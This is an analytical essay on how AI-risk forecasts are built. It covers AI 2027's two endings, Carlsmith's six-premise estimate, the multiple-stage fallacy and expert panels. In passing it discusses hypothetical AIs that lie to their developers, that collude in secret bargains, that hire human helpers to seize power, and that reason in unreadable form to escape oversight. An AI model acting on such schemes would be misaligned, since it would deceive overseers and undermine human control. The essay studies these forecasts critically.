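In the introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending, repeatedly asking themselves what would happen next. By their account, they scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold, and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts.

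They had no particular ending in mind, and following what seemed most plausible led them to the race. They wrote the slowdown afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. For that ending, they chose the outcome first and looked for the likeliest way to reach it. Such a search can show that a good outcome is possible, but it is weak evidence that the outcome is likely.

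Even the more natural method doesn't produce a probable story, because the conjunction rule also applies to a chain of likely steps. The method also tends to leave out surprises, since each particular surprise is unlikely. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's personal view, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and notes that real history includes wars, terrorist attacks and scandals. The researcher observes that adding a few such events would make the story feel more like history, but that those particular events would probably not occur.

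The tabletop exercises produced a much wider range of outcomes than the scenario's two endings. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for eight to fourteen people, which the group had by then run more than 30 times. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it is the last point in the scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Sometimes Taiwan is invaded, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

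The authors' confidence therefore ends about six months before the vote. A scenario that branched in April could have included a war over Taiwan or a government that never intervenes. By October, the authors have already settled many of the questions that turned out differently from game to game.

### How much of the future two endings cover

Suppose the trunk of a branching scenario has a 10% chance of happening. (This is an invented figure, not an estimate for *AI 2027*.) Both endings need the trunk, and they can't both happen, so

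P(trunk and race) + P(trunk and slowdown) ≤ P(trunk) = 10%

If one of the two endings must follow the trunk, together they cover exactly 10% of futures and leave out the other 90%, however the 10% is split between them. With an even split, each ending covers 5%. If the race is nine times as likely as the slowdown, the race covers 9% and the slowdown covers 1%.

The two detailed endings together are less likely than the shared story that leads to them. The committee must vote either to continue or to stop, but the race ending also includes a secret bargain between two AIs and a plague in 2030. If the shared story has a 10% chance of happening, and later events go roughly as described one time in ten whichever way the vote goes, the two endings together have a 1% chance.

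The small story from the first section shows why it matters where a story branches. Suppose the author stops after the AI has hired its helpers and writes two endings, one where the AI takes over and one where it fails. About 101 futures in 1,000 reach that point, and the AI takes over in 15 of them and fails in the other 86. With both endings, the story covers about 10% of the possible futures instead of 1.5%, but readers have no new reason to expect a takeover.

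| Where the story branches | Chance of getting that far | Ends in takeover | Ends without takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the AI tries to take power | 30% | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| After it hires people | 10.1% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| After it gains a decisive advantage | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

An early branch point covers more of the future but leaves each ending more to explain. A late one allows short endings, but events will probably depart from the story before reaching it. In this example, the two endings are equally likely only if the story branches just before the last step. Anyone who assumed even odds at the middle branch point would put the chance of takeover by this route at 5%, which is more than three times too high.

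### Which doubts a branch can answer

A reader of a story that ends in disaster may suspect that the author thinks nothing can be done. A second ending counters that suspicion and shows where the author thinks people could still change the outcome. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is equally misaligned before the vote in each ending, so the hopeful ending doesn't depend on the AI turning out to be harmless.

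How much the vote matters depends on two further probabilities. Let v be the chance that the committee votes to slow down, a the chance that people stay in control if it does, and b the chance that they stay in control if it doesn't. Then

P(people stay in control, given the trunk) = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Suppose a vote to slow down is 50% likely, and people stay in control 40% of the time after that vote and 10% of the time after the opposite one. Overall, people then stay in control 25% of the time, and voting to slow down raises their chance by 30 percentage points. A reader who thinks a slowdown would almost never work might replace the 40% with 12%, so that the vote adds only 2 points. A scenario with one good ending and one bad ending doesn't show which estimate is right, because it gives only one example of what might follow each vote.

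The slowdown needs a good deal of luck after the vote. The researchers have to catch Agent-4 lying and learn to align a powerful AI in a few months. OpenBrain's rivals have to give up their computing power without fighting in court. Some of the people in charge imagine taking over the world, and all of them have to fail or hold back. China has to decide against going to war over the American lead, which it considers doing. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three.

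The vote also depends on OpenBrain being lucky enough to catch Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that the company never would. There would then be no memo, no Oversight Committee and no vote, and OpenBrain would continue as in the race ending without anyone having chosen to. The branch may therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance that the company would get to make this decision.

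Both endings leave open the doubts about the story before it splits, most importantly about the speed of progress. A reviewer in Inference Magazine agreed in 2025 that AI would eventually automate AI research, but thought the scenario exaggerated how much a superhuman programmer would help. By the reviewer's account, the authors assumed that such a programmer would make research about five times as fast. The reviewer estimated between 20% faster and three times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments that use scarce computing power. If the reviewer is right, OpenBrain would not have Agent-4 in September 2027, so the committee would have no reason to vote.

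The AIs in the scenario go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task during 2027. The AI Futures Project thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, that year's changes would take about five years, which would leave time for elections, new laws and several generations of safety research, and neither ending describes any of these.

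Both endings also have the same number of leading companies. Early in the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. MIRI's researcher called this "very wrong" and expected the gaps to stay small, because employees change companies, talk at parties and publish results. If several companies were equally close to superintelligence, a vote by one company's committee couldn't slow the others down.

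Both endings assume that American leaders will try hard to defeat China. In the race ending, the President refuses to negotiate because the United States is winning. In the slowdown ending, he hears the case for a deal but chooses "We win, they lose" instead. Inference Magazine found this assumption extremely unrealistic, since great powers know how dangerous it is to threaten each other's ability to deter an attack, and neither ending addresses that objection.

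The uncertainty over whether AIs will keep thinking in English would also have justified a branch. In March 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-3 a way of thinking in long lists of numbers that people can't read. The AI Futures Project notes that the AIs that first automate research might still think mostly in English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story more optimistic. The slowdown ending brings readable thinking back after the crisis, but neither ending covers a world in which companies never gave it up.

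### The dispute over the hopeful ending

Some readers think that only one of the two endings is credible. A MIRI researcher called the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and wrote that the slowdown ending contains many "wildly optimistic miracles". The researcher did not object to exercises in hope, but thought writers should label them clearly.

Part of the disagreement is about how the public would react. After the leak, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and public pressure helps decide the vote in the slowdown ending. MIRI's researcher concludes from the same 20% that the vast majority still don't take the danger seriously. The researcher expected many respectable people to dismiss the newspaper's story as exaggerated and keep talking about beating China.

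*AI 2027* concedes a lot of this. A notice on the slowdown ending says that it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and that its writers don't endorse many of the actions in it. They describe it as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through with luck, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. They do think the committee is right to slow down. Many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to them to be aiming for something like this ending, and they invited both companies to write their own version.

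The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how unlikely the slowdown is. But the concession weakens the comparison between the endings. Since the authors chose favourable assumptions about alignment as well as a different vote, readers can't tell how much of the good outcome comes from the vote and how much from luck. A third ending, in which the committee slows down and the safety research still fails, would have helped to separate the two.

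One reader asked for a different addition, a good ending based on actions the authors actually recommend. An author replied that they had tried to write one. In their outline, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find clear evidence of misalignment, and the two countries sign a treaty against building AI smarter than humans. Researchers then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve the problem, and a large part of humanity gets a say in what the eventual AI should value. The authors gave up because they found it hard to make this ending feel realistic.

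The reader suggested that large changes of policy always sound unrealistic in advance. Few people would have believed a forecast that the next Soviet leader would let the republics break away. This is a fair warning against judging a plan by how well it works as a story. But when writers can't find a believable way to reach an outcome they want, the outcome may be unlikely. We can't tell from the difficulty which explanation is right. In July 2026 the group published the plan it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040.

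### Do two endings suggest even odds?

The main text of *AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending. It comes closest in a box just before the vote, where the AI Futures Project explains that the race ending followed what seemed most plausible, while the slowdown ending followed what would most likely leave humans in control instead. This suggests the authors think the race ending is more likely, but readers can't tell whether they think it is twice as likely as the slowdown or fifty times as likely.

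Other features of the scenario could make its two endings seem equally likely. Each begins with a 6–4 committee vote, so humanity's fate depends on two members changing sides. But the close vote doesn't show how likely the writers thought each ending was. They could have written the same vote even if they thought slowing down was almost impossible.

Tversky and Koehler's support theory, from the previous section, gives another reason to expect this effect. Two endings with similar amounts of detail may receive similar support, which would make each seem about 50% likely whatever the real odds. But support also depends on what readers already believe, so someone who expects governments to race won't give the slowdown equal support just because it is equally long.

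Nobody appears to have tested this on readers of *AI 2027*. Professional readers' accounts of it suggest a different mistake, forgetting the hopeful ending. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* summed it up as the scenario in which human-level AI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all". Axios described it as a report predicting dire outcomes. MIRI's researcher discussed both endings, but opened by saying that the scenario's authors see a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years.

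These are a critic, a news outlet and a researcher who agrees with the pessimists, so they may not be typical. A headline also has room for only one ending, and extinction is more newsworthy than a committee that acts in time. Still, if many readers come away with the same impression, the second ending softens the story less than its length suggests. It may help readers who reach it. In reply to worries about how people react to the scenario, one author mentioned the slowdown ending as a step the group had already taken to encourage a healthy response.

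Authors could prevent both mistakes by printing their odds beside each ending, in a line such as "We think the race is four times as likely as the slowdown." The five authors might not agree on a number, but they could give a range.

### Adding more branches

*AI 2027* has two endings, which its writers knew were too few. They had explored many other branches while drafting it and encouraged readers to start new ones wherever they thought the story first went wrong. On their AI Futures Project page, they offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for changing the writers' minds on an important forecast, and $100 for each error found. They named three existing stories that would have earned the $2,500, including Joshua Clymer's story of a takeover within two years.

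The project led David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas to early drafts, to write another branch. Sceptics could also bet against the authors, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* confirmed the first two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 that no AI would become a superhuman programmer by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would prove less accurate than an earlier one by Kokotajlo. Neither bet depends on how the committee votes. These sceptics were challenging the story's speed and accuracy, which a new ending wouldn't have fixed.

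On 11 January 2026, the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on its blog. Such competition plays only a small part in *AI 2027*, where the American and Chinese AIs quickly strike a bargain. With more contenders, one AI might try to win people's trust by exposing another's plans, or several might cooperate until they had beaten the humans and then fight among themselves. The rivalry might give people some protection, or it might harm them as bystanders.

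A story about rival AIs covers more of the future if it also changes the trunk, the events before the endings split. Suppose *AI 2027*'s trunk, in which one company is well ahead, has a 10% chance of happening, and a different trunk with several close rivals also has a 10% chance. The two can't both happen, so together they cover up to 20%. Adding a third ending to the original trunk would leave the limit at 10%.

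In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a much larger tree in *The future of AI*, which presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress or AI settles into narrower uses, and in whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or many compete. These two axes alone would give only four combinations, but the full method also uses other factors.

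Each scenario begins with its assumptions, so readers can check them before they read the story. "Plateau" assumes that AI companies run out of good training data, that AI agents struggle with long tasks, that businesses adopt AI slowly and that investors lose interest. In the story, progress has largely stalled by late 2026. In early 2027, a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt to revive it with a training run five times larger than any previous public one.

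In the ending called "A bright winter", the attempt fails and AI stocks collapse, but cheap and useful tools spread, and by 2029 most people treat AI as an ordinary part of life. In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A group of researchers removes its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments around the world. By mid-2028, governments are banning the open release of large models.

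The branch in "Plateau" depends on whether a training run works, which nobody can decide, whereas the one in *AI 2027* depends on a committee's vote on whether to slow down. "Plateau" therefore lets policymakers see how their plans would fare if the technology surprised them, but it gives them less guidance on which decision to make. In its second ending, the new model works reliably on long tasks. This contradicts one of the scenario's own assumptions and makes the two endings almost separate scenarios with a common introduction.

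"Plateau" also shows how a trunk, the part of the story that both endings share, can fail. Its agents lose track of long tasks, which fits badly with the METR estimate that the Government Office for Science cited in its own scenarios. Both endings follow a stall in AI progress, so if AI doesn't stall, both are wrong as told, including the one where progress starts again.

CFG's other four scenarios don't depend on a plateau. In "Big AI", for instance, capable AI agents make a few companies dominant. In one ending, tireless digital workers bring growth but leave labour and ethics behind. In the other, those companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. If the five scenarios were mutually exclusive and each had a 10% chance, their endings could cover up to 50% of the probability, whereas ten endings to just one of them could cover at most 10%.

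The set takes a long time to read and is hard to remember. It runs to about 138,000 characters, or more than 20,000 words, and describes five different worlds. Each ending gets only a few pages, which leaves little room for the causal detail that makes a story easy to picture. A government department can assign people to test a policy against all ten endings, but most other readers will probably pick one or two, and they may choose the ones that match what they expect.

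*AI 2027* is long too, but readers have only one company, one rival and one vote to remember, so they can retell it in a minute. That would be very hard with ten endings branching from five different storylines. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. Its blunt title and Alexander's prose probably contributed at least as much to its reach as the number of endings.

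## A probability for each step

Readers of *AI 2027* can't tell how likely its authors thought either ending was. An author can remove that doubt by cutting a story into steps, estimating the chance of each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results:

P(all the steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(last step given all the earlier ones)

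The 1.5% for the small story came from this formula, which holds whether or not the steps influence one another. An author who gives a probability for each step admits how much less likely the whole story becomes under the conjunction rule, and a reader who disagrees with a figure can replace it and multiply again.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the best-known estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely misaligned AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered AI systems that are "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware", which he calls APS systems. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or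 persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
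| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and expected liability and public anger to discourage companies from using systems they doubted. For the fifth, he thought that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, was far short of the loss of all human power, but that a world that had let things go that far would already be in serious trouble.

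Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had general doubts, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

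In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't easily explain all of that increase. Even if the first premise were certain, the other five figures would give only about 8%, so he had probably also become more worried about what happens once such systems exist.

Carlsmith's premises are broad conditions, whereas the steps of the small story are specific events. If an AI can't hire anyone without revealing itself, the small story is false, but all six of Carlsmith's premises could still be true. His fifth premise covers every way AI systems could take power from people, including through money, weapons, persuasion and methods nobody has thought of. His premises are therefore more like steps that many stories share, and multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of a large family of futures.

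Even so, this family of scenarios leaves out some catastrophes. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore called the product of his probabilities a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the missing cases.

This breadth makes the estimate more credible but harder to picture, because readers can't visualise a premise about whether one kind of system is harder to build than another. An author could calculate the estimate from the premises and illustrate one of them with a short story, as long as readers understand that the probability applies to the premise and not to the story.

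### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying badly judged probabilities for each step gives a misleadingly low result, was a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver outlined "six stages of doom" for Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 2% chance of winning it. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016) says Silver raised this to about 5% in September. Fortune (2016) reported that he was still giving Trump only 12% or 13% in early January, but Trump won the nomination.

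Six stages, each given a 50% chance, have a combined probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, which rounds to Silver's original figure of 2%. Sam Wang, who runs a rival forecasting site at Princeton, argued in *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that the six-stage theory had committed Silver's team to a wrong path. Silver, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. The estimate's slow rise while Trump kept leading is better evidence of a mistake than his victory alone, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty.

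In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quoted Yudkowsky's diagnosis and then disputed part of it. Yudkowsky described three errors: people fail to update on the earlier steps, avoid assigning high probabilities, and forget other routes to the same outcome.

**Failing to update.** Each estimate should assume that all the earlier steps have happened and take into account what that would reveal about the world. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the Trump he believed in during 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have imagined what he would believe about Trump after watching him win everything up to March. Yudkowsky added that even people who know this rule update too little, because an imagined surprise affects them less than a real one.

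The size of the error is easy to calculate in an invented example. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the favourable world, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and in the unfavourable one each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is gives any single step a 60% chance, halfway between the two. Multiplying six of these gives

0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%

But all six steps will happen in 53% of favourable worlds and in fewer than 0.1% of unfavourable ones. The true probability is the average of the two:

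(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 26.6%

The forecaster's answer is less than a fifth of the correct one. An estimate of 60% is good for each step taken alone, but the forecaster is wrong to use it again after the first step. Out of 100 futures, 50 are favourable, and the first step happens in 45 of these. It also happens in 15 of the 50 unfavourable futures. If the first step happens, the probability that the world is favourable therefore rises to 45 out of 60, or 75%. The chance of the second step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 75%. Repeating this calculation for each later step and multiplying the chances of all the steps gives the correct answer.

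| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, before the step | Correct chance of the step | Running product | Running product with 60% every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 89.8% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

After three steps have happened, the chance that the other three all happen should be about 70%. A forecaster still using 60% for each would put it at 22%. For Trump, the favourable world might be one in which he was a much better campaigner than commentators supposed. Each stage he survived made that world more likely, and so raised his chance of surviving the next.

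Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. In Carlsmith's argument, AI systems first do a trillion dollars of damage, and he thought such disasters might lead to new laws or worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. Ignoring that reaction would make the final probability too high.

**Avoiding high probabilities.** Many people are reluctant to say that something is 95% or 99% likely, so each added step tends to lower the combined probability whether or not it adds real doubt. Suppose a forecaster thinks a step is 80% likely, and somebody divides it into four equally likely smaller steps. To be consistent, he should give each one almost 95%. If he says 80% each time because it sounds cautious, the combined probability drops to 41%, although he has learned nothing. Yudkowsky warned that a sceptic can exploit this by listing more steps, even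 if readers supply all the numbers themselves.

**Forgetting other routes.** Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the listed route only, so the outcome may be more likely than the product suggests. Yudkowsky didn't think leaving out other routes had mattered much in Silver's forecast, since a candidate can hardly win a nomination without going through the primaries. It matters far more for AI takeover, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI could gain power.

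An author who wants a high figure can mislead readers in the opposite way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small errors also add up when a writer lists many alternative routes to one outcome. If twenty independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. A writer who gives each route 3%, which still sounds modest, gets about 46%.

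### Soares's criticism and Carlsmith's answer

Soares thought Carlsmith had fallen into this trap. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. He worked from a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, where Carlsmith gave three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's own figures were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

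Soares criticized the method because someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. He noticed the same problem in his own estimates. When he put quick figures on all six premises, he got 69%, compared with 77% for three, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't raised his later estimates enough.

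This explanation doesn't fit Carlsmith's shorter version very well. If caution had pushed each of his three answers towards 50%, he would have ended up near 12.5%, but he got just under 5%. But he already had the 5% in mind and tried to keep his versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the figure is right.

Carlsmith had also rewritten the argument as a case for survival, to check whether the gloomy wording affected his answers. Soares replied that this didn't help. Humanity survives in that version if any one premise fails, so hesitant answers, near 50% on each of six premises, put the chance of survival close to 63 in 64. For a real test, he wanted a list of things that must all go right. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone who gave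 these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at only 22.5%. Soares later took this approach in his longer list of requirements for survival. Another reviewer similarly complained that the report treats catastrophe as something to avoid, when safety is a state that people first have to reach.

Carlsmith found the survival list helpful but doubted that humanity needs everything on it. People might succeed with less than twenty years, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve the problem if it turned out to be easy. The list shows how easily cautious answers can support either conclusion. A 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival can't both be right, so anyone who accepts both has to decide which list contains unnecessary steps.

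More generally, Carlsmith answered that some claims do consist of many separate parts. To judge a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. His rule was to divide an argument where its real uncertainties lie, and to make any hidden cause that links several steps a step of its own. A forecaster in 2015 could have first asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, then estimated his chances separately for each answer. In the example of the two worlds, this means asking which world we are in before estimating any of the six steps.

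For AI, Carlsmith suggested a few such hidden causes, including that AI might improve very suddenly, that civilisation might be generally incompetent, or that Yudkowsky might simply be right about most things. He also sketched an argument with only two steps, that AI with broadly human abilities arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens next. This avoids having to estimate how a long series of steps depend on each other, but readers get little help in judging the very broad second step.

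He conceded part of the criticism. He had been thinking of raising the probability of his fifth premise, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it is more likely to be able to take over completely. But he saw little connection between how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align, except that the same people tend to be pessimistic about both. He also doubted that routes outside his six premises made up more than half of the danger.

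The criticism justifies raising Carlsmith's figure, but not to 77%. If other routes made up half the danger, which is more than Carlsmith believed, a 5% estimate would only double. To reach Soares's figure, a reader also has to share his views about AI and about how badly people will handle it.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

Giving each step a probability is harder to do well when the chain is longer. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges had put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The AI had to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that people must already be using it on a large scale. They said they were so optimistic about AI that they had invested their careers in it, and Sanders worked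 at OpenAI.

Their first five steps concern technology. They gave a 60% chance to inventing the necessary algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AIs to learn faster than humans, and 16% to getting running costs below $25 an hour. They gave 60% to cheap, capable robots and 46% to a huge expansion in the supply of chips and electricity. The other five steps are avoiding delays past 2043 from regulation (70%), caution prompted by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%). Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

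Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They expected readers to object that they had ignored other routes or failed to update on earlier steps. They replied that they had kept the steps generic, with no rigid assumptions about which algorithms would work, and had adjusted their estimates to fit a world on its way to transformative AI. In such a world, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but they also thought war and regulation were more likely, because other countries and frightened workers would react.

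These are better answers than most authors give, but they don't fully account for the speed of AI progress, a hidden cause that links nearly all ten steps. If the main inventions arrive in 2030, there are thirteen years left to build factories and recover from a recession by 2043. If they arrive in 2041, almost any delay would mean missing that date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression in twenty years at about 10%, and guessed that half of such depressions would push the AI past 2043. That share should be much lower if the inventions arrive early.

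They also wrote that reaching more than 10% would take probabilities that feel unreasonably high. Their ten figures have a geometric mean of about 58%, and a mean of 79% would bring the product to 10%. Whether 79% is too high for a typical step depends on the evidence, and a tendency to avoid high probabilities would also make it feel too high. The low result surprised Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had previously thought transformative AI more likely. They trusted the multiplication over their earlier judgement, but such a surprise is also a good reason to recheck the steps.

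Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps show where they differ from other writers. They estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second and used this to judge how much computing an AI would need. Karnofsky's argument from the number of AI copies assumed 10¹⁴, which is at least a million times less and falls outside the range to which they gave 80% probability. A reader who adopts Karnofsky's figure would consider low running costs almost certain, and changing that step alone raises the product of the probabilities from 0.4% to about 2.5%. AI would also need far fewer chips, and if that step became certain too, the product would be above 5%.

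Nobody can check the forecast before 2043, but it looks too low now. AI has improved quickly at long software tasks since 2023, so the steps about algorithms and learning should have higher probabilities than 60% and 40%. Even if both steps were certain, the overall probability would be only 1.7%. If the step about running costs were also certain, it would be about 10%. The remaining steps depend on robots, factories and politics, and we can infer less about those from better software.

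Experts surveyed more recently expect powerful AI much sooner than a 0.4% chance by 2043 would suggest, although they were answering a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the Institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050. Combining the two medians gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050, about a hundred times the 0.4% estimate. The survey's target doesn't require robots or a price of $25 an hour, and it allows seven more years, but those differences would have to explain the whole gap for the two estimates to be consistent.

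### Finding out where people disagree

A list of steps can be useful even if the probability obtained by multiplying them together is unreliable. Carlsmith wrote that his main aim was to set out the arguments in a way that helps people debate them, and his exchange with Soares shows where the two disagree. Soares put the probability of all six premises at 69%, while Carlsmith put it at 5%. Much of the difference comes from two premises, that safe systems would be difficult to build and that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of human power. Carlsmith gave each of them 40%, while Soares gave them 90% and 95%. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for those two premises alone, his overall probability would rise to about 27%.

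Once Soares and Carlsmith had found these differences, they could argue about evidence. Soares thought few AI systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to wipe out humanity. He also expected people to waste any warning, as he believed they had with COVID-19. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Neither example settles the question, but a reader can see what the dispute is about, which comparing 5% with 77% would not show.

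Other people can estimate the steps too. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to review the report and estimate its premises. Carlsmith reproduced each forecaster's probabilities and linked to individual reviews in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. But the steps have to be clear enough that everyone interprets them the same way, and Carlsmith admitted that his were too imprecise for a proper forecasting contest.

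The blogger jefftk went further and defended the multiplication. Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In reply, jefftk said he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought a simulation of him was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a world advanced enough to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers. He had looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none with a serious chance. He had also wanted it to work, so he had no motive to invent obstacles.

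He added that businesses often predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by estimating the share who get through each stage and multiplying, which he wrote works much better than guessing the final share. Listing the stages also guards against the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how much can go wrong with a plan. The comparison supports the arithmetic more than it supports forecasts about AI, because a shop can measure each stage on thousands of customers. Nobody has observed an AI attempting a takeover, so every figure in Carlsmith's chain is a judgement.

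### Probabilities for whole scenarios

Forecasters can avoid multiplying step probabilities by putting a probability on a whole scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute does something close to this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes it, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

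The Institute asks experts which of the three scenarios best matches reality. If it asked whether everything in the rapid scenario would happen, the conjunction rule would make the probability very low. A future with superb AI programmers and no new cure for cancer may still resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two. Each scenario represents every future that is closer to it than to the others, so it can include vivid details without each one lowering its probability. Each panelist must choose exactly one scenario, so the shares add up to 100%, which prevents the inflated totals that Tetlock found among his experts.

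The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the results for 2030 as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the Institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert therefore expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment on the launch post, the Institute agreed to correct its wording.

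The difference can be large. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both would answer 23%, even though the first expert gives rapid progress no chance.

Even a properly worded average would hide how much the experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two sources each account for about half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions. Unlike Carlsmith's premises, a single figure for a scenario doesn't show what the experts disagree about. The researchers partly make up for this by analysing 1.7 million words of the panelists' explanations.

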